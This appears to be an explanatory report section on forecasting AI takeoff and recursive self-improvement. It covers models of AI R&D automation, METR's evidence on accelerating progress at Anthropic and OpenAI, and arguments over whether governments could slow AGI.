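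How fast the last stage goes depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, with Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if taste is the only thing improving. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the old model. More computing power can keep a takeoff going when better taste alone would not.

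The new model moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. Hardly any of that five-year shift came from new evidence. About two years came from assuming a smaller effect from early automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised parameters each added about one year. When the old model gave a median of December 2028, Lifland distrusted it enough to put his own at 2030. That adjustment now looks sensible, and it shows how much a forecast like this depends on judgment from outside the model.

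Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026 the group added two ways to estimate that date, based on the revenue of AI companies and on "coding uplift", which is how many times more productive AI makes programmers.

The uplift method can be worked by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as productive (an uplift of 2), that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Raising the target uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. But if the starting uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value,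 the wait more than doubles to 44 months.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found encouraging. The agreement is weak confirmation because he chose the inputs for each method, though AI Futures Project members tried not to look at the results while choosing. The group also changed the model so that AI systems must be retrained before they can benefit from better software. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, as Ord's argument about generation time would suggest. Readers of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noticed that Kokotajlo and Lifland were no closer to agreeing than before, despite sharing a model, which Lifland called somewhat concerning.

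In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. The most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They now all expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, a somewhat more demanding milestone than AGI, will arrive before 2028.

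They reached some of the new dates by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7. In those, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. But these are the few runs in which everything went unusually fast, and the date moves later if they must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3, which would put AI's share at about 1.2, so the new dates depend heavily on one uncertain measurement.

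Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%. One objection, in a discussion in the newsletter Second Thoughts, is that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centers, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A reply there points out that the leading companies' revenue has since exceeded the prediction.

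The objection was a good one, because the whole scenario depends on the speed-up of research. But by the November calculation, the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large reversal in nine months probably reflects the difficulty of measuring the speed-up as much as its actual growth.

### Ideas that arrive at random

All the methods described so far produce smooth curves, and only the shape of the curve is uncertain. Li and colleagues instead model progress as a series of separate ideas. Each idea multiplies software efficiency by a fixed factor, and the wait for the next one is random. As the software improves, the average wait gets shorter. They call this a "Good process", after I. J. Good.

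The inputs are λ and β from Jones's equation, the current pace of progress, and the size of an idea. Li and colleagues prove that the process certainly blows up if r is above 1 and never does otherwise, so luck affects only the date. To illustrate how much the date can vary, they use the values of Chan and colleagues, which put r at about 1.39 and the present doubling time at 4.5 months.

They also calculate how long it would take to notice the acceleration. Their observer sees every idea arrive and has to decide whether ideas are arriving at a constant or an increasing rate, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The times below are in months.

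| Gain from each idea | Average blow-up date | 90% range | Ideas needed to decide | Average wait to decide | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

When progress comes from many small ideas, the luck averages out, so the date of the blow-up is predictable to within about a month, and the observer finds out with most of the time still left. When each idea doubles efficiency, the blow-up could come in ten months or in more than two and a half years, and the observer can't tell until month 17, when progress is already about ten times as fast as at the start.

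Smaller ideas shorten the observer's wait because they arrive more often. If each idea is half the size, the observer needs about 1.6 times as many, but they arrive twice as often, so the wait falls by about a fifth.

A real observer would do worse than the one in the table, who knows the original rate exactly and how strong any acceleration would be. Not knowing the original rate probably raises the number of ideas needed by another 60%, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas is enough. People outside a lab also can't see ideas arrive, only the papers and new models that follow, often months later.

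The forecast's relative precision stays the same as the blow-up approaches. With ideas that double efficiency, the 90% range always runs from about half the expected remaining time to 1.7 times it. For a government that expects 12 months, that range is about 6 to 20 months. If it needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so a government that started then would have less than a 95% chance of being ready.

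Uncertainty about r makes the late dates much later. Li and colleagues turned the range that Ho and Whitfill estimated for computer vision, about 0.7 to 2.1, into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to the blow-up is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. An average date for the singularity would be meaningless even if the singularity were certain, because an r barely above 1 can delay the blow-up almost indefinitely, which makes the average wait infinite.

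As with Ord's generation time, any fixed delay before new software joins the research effort removes the blow-up, but growth is still very fast. With a three-month delay, the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain (about 10 doublings) becomes a millionfold gain (about 20) roughly half a year later.

The model's main weakness is that nobody knows how big an idea is. A new network design and a small fix to a training run would both count as ideas, and nobody has measured anything that corresponds to the size that matters most to the results. The model also leaves out shortages of data and computing power, and it keeps r constant. Li and colleagues present their dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

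### Breaking the question into parts

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) instead drew the debate as a diagram. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, boxes represent disputed questions and arrows show how the answer to one affects another. The inputs are judgments such as how hard it is to improve intelligence near the human level and whether unused hardware will be available when human-level AI arrives. The four outputs are whether there will be an intelligence explosion, whether there will be a discontinuity not caused by self-improvement, how fast the economy will grow, and whether many projects or only a few will have the most capable AI.

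In the project's summary, Yudkowsky expects both the explosion and the discontinuity, while Christiano expects only the explosion. The economist Robin Hanson expects neither, but still thinks the economy could double every few weeks or months. A skeptic could also expect neither and think each doubling will take years.

In the part of the diagram about jumps, the first question is whether hardware or software will be ready last. If it is software, a jump could come from a "missing gear", a final piece without which the rest hardly works. For example, a simulated brain that is 99% finished probably doesn't have 99% of the abilities of a finished one. Otherwise, whether there is a jump depends on how many breakthroughs remain, which the project assumes are all about the same size. If AI is halfway to human level, the last breakthrough covers a quarter of the whole distance if two remain, but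 only 1% if fifty remain.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. Past breakthroughs seem to have varied enormously in size, and fifty remaining steps could include one giant one at the end. The project also had no fixed definition of a breakthrough. It suggested that "few" might mean up to two new paradigms and nine smaller advances, but two people who agree about everything that still has to happen could count the breakthroughs differently.

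Breaking a question up can also give false precision. The software route to an explosion depends on three conditions: improvements don't get much harder, no ceiling lies just above human level, and progress depends on intelligence rather than on slow physical processes. Someone who gives each a 60% chance and multiplies them gets 22%. But if the three tend to be true or false together, the chance that all hold could be as high as 60%. The arrows record such connections, but forecasters still have to estimate how strong they are.

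### What the models assume about the threshold

None of these methods reveals a threshold at AGI. In the AI Futures Model, milestones mark points on a curve, and the same formulas apply before and after each one.

The model assumes that AI will fully automate coding at some finite level of capability. It represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve, and the forecasters set the top of the curve slightly above 100%. If the top were exactly 100%, a few tasks would always remain for people. The AI Futures Project considers that unrealistic, and it may be right, but its choice of parameter assumes an answer to the weak-links dispute that Jones and Tonetti have with their critics.

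MTAIR makes a different assumption, that economic growth will accelerate along with AI's capabilities if there is an intelligence explosion. This leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about diffusion, so its diagram can't be evidence against them.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume premise 5. Since August 2026 the group has stated explicitly that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 is therefore conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development.

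But a large acceleration doesn't depend on all of these choices. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't require fully automated coding or superhuman research taste. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, with people still doing a very small share of the work.

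## Has AI progress already broken from its earlier trend?

AI progress has probably sped up, but at different times depending on the company and the measure. Benchmark scores began rising faster around October 2025 at Anthropic and about a year earlier at OpenAI, yet OpenAI's models hardly improved at predicting text until February 2026. Anyone who thinks AI caused these trend breaks (dates when the slope of a measured trend changes) has to explain why they came at different times.

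### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with a combined effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

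METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, on which Mythos Preview appeared to jump. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Other reasonable analytical choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

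When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, and it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

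Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers, which is believable, since a list of what made one company's research faster would be useful to its competitors. But the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

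### Was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) responded to the assessment with a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments. In 2024, scores on Epoch AI's public index began rising about twice as fast when OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Almost all of the speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024, but they did by about the same amount in late 2025.

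So each company sped up once, about twofold, rather than the whole field speeding up twice. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. This explanation would also help account for METR's figure of 1.4, since the earlier trend for all developers already includes OpenAI's faster pace.

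It's a good objection, and the public data can't rule it out. METR in effect answers that other factors helped start the acceleration, but AI now sustains most of it. That could be true, but METR's reasons are in the redacted part.

Mythos Preview makes the trend harder to interpret. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a one-off jump at Mythos Preview fits well if progress is also about 1.6 times as fast afterwards. That figure rises to 1.7 if the speedup starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the new model. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast.

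Progress at Anthropic has probably accelerated, though perhaps by less than a factor of 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and no change of pace. But Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, are too far above the old trend for a single jump to explain them.

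### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had already said in its public risk report in August that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

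The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses it if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future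 models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. The measure is loss, a model's error in predicting text, which is higher when the model gives less probability, on average, to each piece of text that comes next. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

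*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that models give to the correct next piece of text had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%. Standard scaling laws would suggest a gradual slowdown instead.

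Nine months at the new pace would bring more than five years of progress at the old one. But the sevenfold estimate is fragile because the old pace was so close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. METR gets a speedup of four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

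One possible reason for the flat stretch is that OpenAI failed to scale up this kind of training for about two years. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the company then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis that any claim of AI-driven acceleration has to beat.

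A made-up example shows how well it could fit. Suppose a company's research could lower its models' loss by 0.05 every year. The company releases those gains in 2022 and 2023, releases nothing in 2024 and 2025, and then releases three years of gains in 2026.

| Year | Research progress | Measured fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2023 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2024 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2025 | 0.05 | 0 |
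| 2026 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The measured decline averages 0.025 a year through 2025 and then rises to 0.15, six times as fast, although the research never sped up. These numbers are close to OpenAI's real ones. If gw's catch-up explanation is right, the decline should slow once the delayed gains run out. The explanation will be hard to defend if the decline stays this steep through 2027.

The measurement could also exaggerate the break. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also began dividing text into longer pieces with GPT-4o, and longer pieces are harder to predict. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the curve would leave out some of the progress after GPT-4, and the flat stretch would look flatter than it was.

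On December 4, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, responded with the company's own curve. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two curves aren't directly comparable because the companies used different data. Still, Anthropic had no similar flat stretch to make up for, so catching up can't explain a faster decline there. Progress probably sped up modestly at both companies, and most of the sevenfold figure is probably specific to OpenAI.

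### Why the capability scores didn't break too

If OpenAI's models suddenly got much better at predicting text, we would expect them to improve faster at everything else too. But neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index has a break in early 2026.

Loss measures only the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss is unaffected by the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

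In a December 5 research note summarized by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that a model's score depends on how well it predicts text and how well it uses a long answer, for instance to reason through a problem in many steps. OpenAI's progress may have shifted from one to the other. Suppose a score rises by 15 points in 2025, all from better reasoning, and by another 15 in 2026, with 10 from better prediction and 5 from better reasoning. The score rises equally in both years, even though prediction improved only in the second.

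METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. It's plausible, but an explanation with two hidden quantities that can each speed up or slow down can fit almost any mismatch. One could test it by scoring the same models while limiting them to very short answers. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons show an earlier break. METR originally found that the horizons doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that for models released in 2024 and 2025, they doubled about every three and a half months, growing roughly tenfold a year.

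Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists the horizons of several leading models, from which one can work out the doubling times.

| Period | Time horizon | Months between models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | 4 minutes to 40 minutes | 21 | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 (to August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 (to February 2026) | 3 hours to 12 hours | 6 | 3.0 months |

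The doubling time has roughly halved since 2023. It is less clear whether it is still shrinking, because the last row depends on one model, Opus 4.6. GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had half the time horizon, and ending the comparison there would give a doubling time of about four months. A single change of pace around 2024, followed by steady doublings every three and a half months, fits the data about as well as a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

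That change coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, before AI agents could have helped much with research. It is good evidence that progress accelerated, but not that AI caused the acceleration. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, which AI companies have worked especially hard on.

Newer models are hard to place on the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update for the last quarter of 2026, reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. To measure a horizon of several days, evaluators need tasks that take a skilled person at least that long, and someone has to estimate how long each task would take, ideally by paying people to do it. The test is becoming less precise just when a further acceleration would show up in it.

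### Eight times the code

Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but this doesn't measure how much faster its research became, because much of the extra code doesn't lead to research progress.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest economic model, eight times as much code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive, the square root of eight. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as labor, software research becomes about 1.7 times as fast, the square root of 2.8.

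This assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. In an early 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a central estimate of about 1.8. People also have AI write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an extra chart or a single-use tool.

| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Researcher productivity | Pace of software research |
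|---|---|---|---|
| As useful as the old | 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1.8 times as many lines for the same result | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| The same, and half of the rest is worthless | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

So the same eightfold increase is consistent with research that is 70% or 20% faster. Even the top row doesn't account for training compute, which affects capability along with software. If software supplies half of all progress, speeding it up 1.7 times makes overall progress only about 1.35 times as fast.

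Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, does this kind of calculation in reverse, starting from overall progress and inferring how much AI has sped up researchers. If the pace of overall progress has doubled while training compute grew at its usual rate, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra also treats labor and experiments as about equally important, which means the researcher speed-up must be roughly the square of the software speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the doubling comes from AI, Cotra estimates that researchers are 4 to 9 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so the figure today might be about 10. This would be equivalent to every researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, which is a bigger gain than having ten times the staff.

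Staff at Anthropic informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But the code implies a speed-up of 2.8 times at most. AI may have improved a lot since the spring, or it may now help with much more than coding, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Otherwise, AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, and the staff reports don't help much because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

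METR's early trial is the best-known demonstration that developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools are far better now and people know how to use them, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason for caution about self-reported speedups.

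In a survey METR published in May 2026, people reported that AI had made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, a researcher might make ten charts in the time one used to take, but nine of them may not matter. METR sees tentative reasons to think even the value estimates are too high. The same month, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR judged the company's staff survey to be weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

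### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's data, in which Claude leads its internal research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it fully by year's end. Such dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches half of the work in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in October 2026.

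If the ratings are roughly right, the rising share shows that AI is moving from helping with research to directing some of it. Premise 1 of the pivotal-threshold argument requires this change, which seems to have begun before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. The rising share doesn't by itself show that research is faster. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the same work would take 74% of the time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The share could also rise because Claude takes on extra projects that nobody would otherwise have started.

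### Is the acceleration self-sustaining?

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It will compound only if the returns to research effort are above 1 with hardware held fixed. Tom Davidson, who built the compute-based simulation of takeoff, treats this as a separate question from when AI will fully automate research. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he moved strongly toward expecting earlier automation but only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion.

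Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The first stage looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labor. The evidence on the second stage is weaker. A doubling of the pace of progress from extra labor is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic views about computing power, which hold that labor alone could never do that much. However, experiments could still become the bottleneck later. Some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, as with reinforcement learning, which suggests slightly higher returns to effort in the third stage.

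This reasoning mostly assumes that METR is right to attribute the faster progress to AI. Davidson notes that anyone who doubts this should put more weight on the third stage, since something must have sped up progress. But if reinforcement learning was a one-time gain, it is weak evidence about the returns to the next doubling of effort.

Self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace of progress to keep rising, rather than double once and then hold steady. METR's benchmark estimate comes from two straight lines, each showing steady progress, and a year of noisy scores is too short to show that the steeper line is bending upward. Because ideas get harder to find, AI probably has to contribute more and more just to keep progress on that line. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over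 the next year. Another doubling of the pace is therefore possible, but this is a forecast and has not been observed.

Revenue is a possible sign of the wider loop, in which AI earns money that pays for more chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's own growth rate does.

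All of these figures come from companies that were also adding hardware, so they can't show whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. The most useful data would show how much software efficiency a lab gains from each doubling of its research effort, and whether that gain is shrinking. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help answer this, but Anthropic redacted them.

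## Could people still stop or slow the change?

The faster progress at Anthropic and OpenAI depends on people who buy chips, hire researchers and use AI to develop AI. They could decide to do less of this, or a government could make them. Premise 5 of the pivotal-threshold argument is that nobody able to stop the change does so, and most forecasts take this for granted.

Even if nobody can prevent AGI, people may still be able to delay it by years or decades, or build it and then limit its use, for example by keeping it out of AI research. Prevention seems much harder than delay, given Bostrom's conditions for a lasting refusal. Limits on use can do some good even if not everyone obeys them.

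### The Mechanize argument

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. In its comparison, people can put up barriers, but the water reaches the valley floor anyway. All three writers are founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy.

They argue that societies discover technologies in much the same order, no matter who makes the discoveries. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. Isolated societies also converge. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had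 irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and standing armies.

Barnett and colleagues accept that countries can give up a technology with good substitutes. A country without nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead. But nuclear weapons have no good substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They argue that AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

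They also think that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Office work is similar. Suppose an AI assistant lets an accountant who earns $50 an hour do ten hours' work in one. Work that used to take an hour still includes $5 of human pay. An AI that works alone avoids that cost, so it outcompetes the assistant unless it is much more expensive to run, it makes more mistakes, or the law requires a person.

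The conclusion is weaker than the essay's title suggests. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use. They deny only that people can forgo it entirely. If they are right, AGI will come eventually, but that could be in 2030 or 2080.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, the world would have had Gray's telephone instead. But Gray couldn't have replaced Bell if a law had stopped them both. Similarly, if five AI companies are within six months of each other, any one of them can quit without delaying AGI much, but a rule that binds all five delays it until the rule fails or somebody else catches up. So simultaneous invention is a strong argument against relying on one company's restraint, but a much weaker one against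 relying on an agreement that binds all the leading companies.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, also disputes the pattern. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never built carts, and the Incas loaded cargo onto llamas instead of having them pull it. The ancient Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. These cases show that societies can leave a useful invention unused for centuries. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the Aztecs had no neighbors with wagons to compete against, while every AI company has rivals.

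Drago thinks the claim about incentives may be unfalsifiable, because whenever people hold a technology back, Mechanize can answer that the technology's advantages weren't decisive. But we can estimate a technology's profits and military value in advance, so we can judge its advantages without looking at whether people adopted it.

Drago's better argument is that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return, and Google published the design behind modern language models, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable. If such choices sped up AI, people could also have delayed it by choosing differently. Mechanize seems to agree that its choices affect the timing, since its essay ends by inviting engineers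 to help "accelerate the inevitable".

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that technology shapes societies but argues that the route and speed of change still matter. Britain was always going to lose its empire, for example, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if AGI is certain, people who speed it up leave everyone else less time to prepare.

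The Mechanize argument also depends on people staying as bad at coordinating as they have been. Early nineteenth-century Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad, and no other country had agreed to help stop them. Governments can now inspect each other's facilities and watch construction from space. It is uncertain whether they would do this for AI, but past failures don't show that they can't.

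### Technologies that people held back

Three earlier technologies resemble AI in different ways.

| Technology | Profit | Military value | Ease of hiding it | What restraint achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Low for decades | Low for decades | Fairly high | No confirmed human clone |
| Nuclear weapons | Low | Very high | Low | Slower spread, but not prevention |
| Strong encryption | High | High | Very high | A few years' delay at most |
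| Advanced AI | Very high | Very high | Low for training, high for copying | Not yet known |

Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample but think we can learn little from it. A clone of a brilliant scientist would need at least twenty years to grow up, so no country falls behind by waiting. They add that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation. The difference in incentives is important, but a generation would be a very long delay for AGI. If superhuman AI researchers would otherwise arrive in 2027, that delay would give people until the 2050s to prepare.

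Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for a technology with military value. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. No country has used one in war since 1945. So governments failed to prevent nuclear weapons but limited their spread and use considerably. They had two advantages they may lack with AI. Bombs earn little money, so few companies had a reason to resist controls, and making their material takes large facilities that inspectors can find.

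The attempt to control encryption went much worse. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper Chip, which gave the government a back door into encrypted messages. According to Barnett and colleagues, these efforts collapsed within five years because the software had spread worldwide over the internet.

Like a nuclear program, training a leading AI model takes a huge facility, in this case a data center that uses a great deal of power. Once the model exists, it is more like encryption, because anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers that make up the model) can copy them. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling a model before training than after a leak.

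That chance shrinks as software improves. Chan and colleagues used the recent pace, at which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. At that pace, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 800 after seven doublings, or less than three years. A long delay would require slowing research on algorithms too, or repeatedly lowering the hardware limit until it covered fairly ordinary data centers.

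### When belief in inevitability drives the race

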